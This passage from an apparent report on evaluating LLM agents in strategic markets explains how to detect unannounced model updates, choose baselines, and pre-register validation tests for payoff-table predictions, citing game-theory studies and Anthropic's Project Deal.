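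Updates aren't always announced, so the analyst also needs a way to notice them. The analyst can rerun a fixed set of scenarios every month and check whether the results differ by more than the usual variation between runs. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an agent's agreement rate has fallen from 70% to 60%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the analyst needs roughly 350 runs before the change and 350 after it. Twenty independent checks of this kind would have about a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm, so the analyst should follow up any alarm with new runs before redrawing the map. Including a few pairings between hand-written programs helps to locate the cause. These programs don't change, so if their payoffs shift too, the simulator has changed.

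Average behaviour can hide a change in strategy. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth. An update that moved defection to the last round might barely affect the overall rate, so the monthly check should record when agents defect as well as how often. Buscemi and colleagues propose scores for how much a model varies between repeated games, languages, payoffs and rounds. They divide each score by the highest value among the models tested, so a model's score can change when someone adds another model. The undivided values avoid this problem and could be used to measure drift.

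### How to test a map

A validation study should test predictions that the analyst made before seeing the results. It could run as follows:

1. Write down the market, the date, the payoff and the smallest difference that matters, and say whether the map is normative or descriptive.
2. Set aside some pairings before building the table. If the table contains several prompts for one model, set aside all of them together, because near-copies make the test too easy.
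3. Predict the payoffs in those pairings, with margins of error, and the direction of each arrow that depends on them.
4. Make the same predictions with a simple baseline.
5. Before a new agent enters the market, predict what it will earn, which owners would gain by switching to it and how many will have switched by a given date.
6. State what would count as failure, and what would make a run invalid.
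7. Collect the results and publish all of them.

A reasonable baseline for payoffs assumes that each agent is better or worse than the others by the same amount against every opponent. Suppose the analyst of the negotiation game sets aside Tough's payoff against Soft. Against Tough and Fair, Tough averages 1 while the other two agents average 2.5, so Tough is 1.5 worse. The others average 3.5 against Soft, so the baseline predicts 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 for Tough. The true payoff is 6. The baseline gets both of Tough's arrows against Soft wrong and misses the two Tough–Soft equilibria, so a map that predicted 5 would have been worth building. If the baseline does as well as the map, a plain ranking of agents would be just as useful to owners.

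The assumption that behaviour won't change is a hard baseline to beat over a short period. Nash equilibrium shouldn't be the only baseline, because a map can easily predict behaviour better than a textbook equilibrium and still be poor. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises evaluations of language models for relying too heavily on Nash equilibrium.

The failure rule has to allow for luck. Someone guessing the direction of 30 independent arrows would get 20 or more right about 5% of the time, and arrows that share a profile aren't independent, which makes lucky scores more likely. An analyst might therefore declare in advance that the map fails unless its average payoff error is at least a fifth smaller than the baseline's and it gets at least as many arrows right as the baseline does. The count should include only arrows whose true direction can be determined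 from the new runs.

Different results count against different parts of the work:

| Test | A failure counts against |
|---|---|
| Predict a set-aside pairing, then run it in the simulator | The method of filling in missing payoffs |
| Run a pairing in the simulator, then measure it among deployed agents | The simulator |
| Give the new agent to a few owners chosen at random, and compare their gains with the prediction | The normative reading |
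| See whether other owners then adopt it | The descriptive reading |

The trial needs random assignment because logs leave out the pairings that nobody tried. Random assignment also separates the last two tests. If the selected owners gain as predicted but nobody copies them, the payoffs were right and the assumption about how owners choose was wrong. The trial has to stay small, or the new agent will change the market that the prediction was about.

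Rules for invalid runs matter because API failures are common, and an analyst who has already seen the results may be tempted to keep only the runs that suit them. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark of cheap models on a new strategy game, fixed its plan in advance. The researchers ran out of credit with two providers during one batch, which also predated a correction to how the agents handled forced moves. They discarded the whole batch and reran it.

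### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have tested a map of deployed agents this way. The closest work on prediction is by Cuhel and colleagues, whose method forecast models' behaviour in new scenarios after only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios. Its average R² was 0.51, meaning it explained about half of the variation, and its best was 0.70. But they forecast decisions in game scenarios, not payoffs between particular agents or owners' choices.

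Anthropic ran Project Deal to measure differences between models, not to test a prediction from a payoff table. It did not run an all-Haiku market, so running one could be an easy first test of such a prediction. An analyst could estimate payoffs from the markets Anthropic did run, publish a forecast of how many deals traders in an all-Haiku market would make and how they would split the gains, and then ask a new group of volunteers to trade in one.
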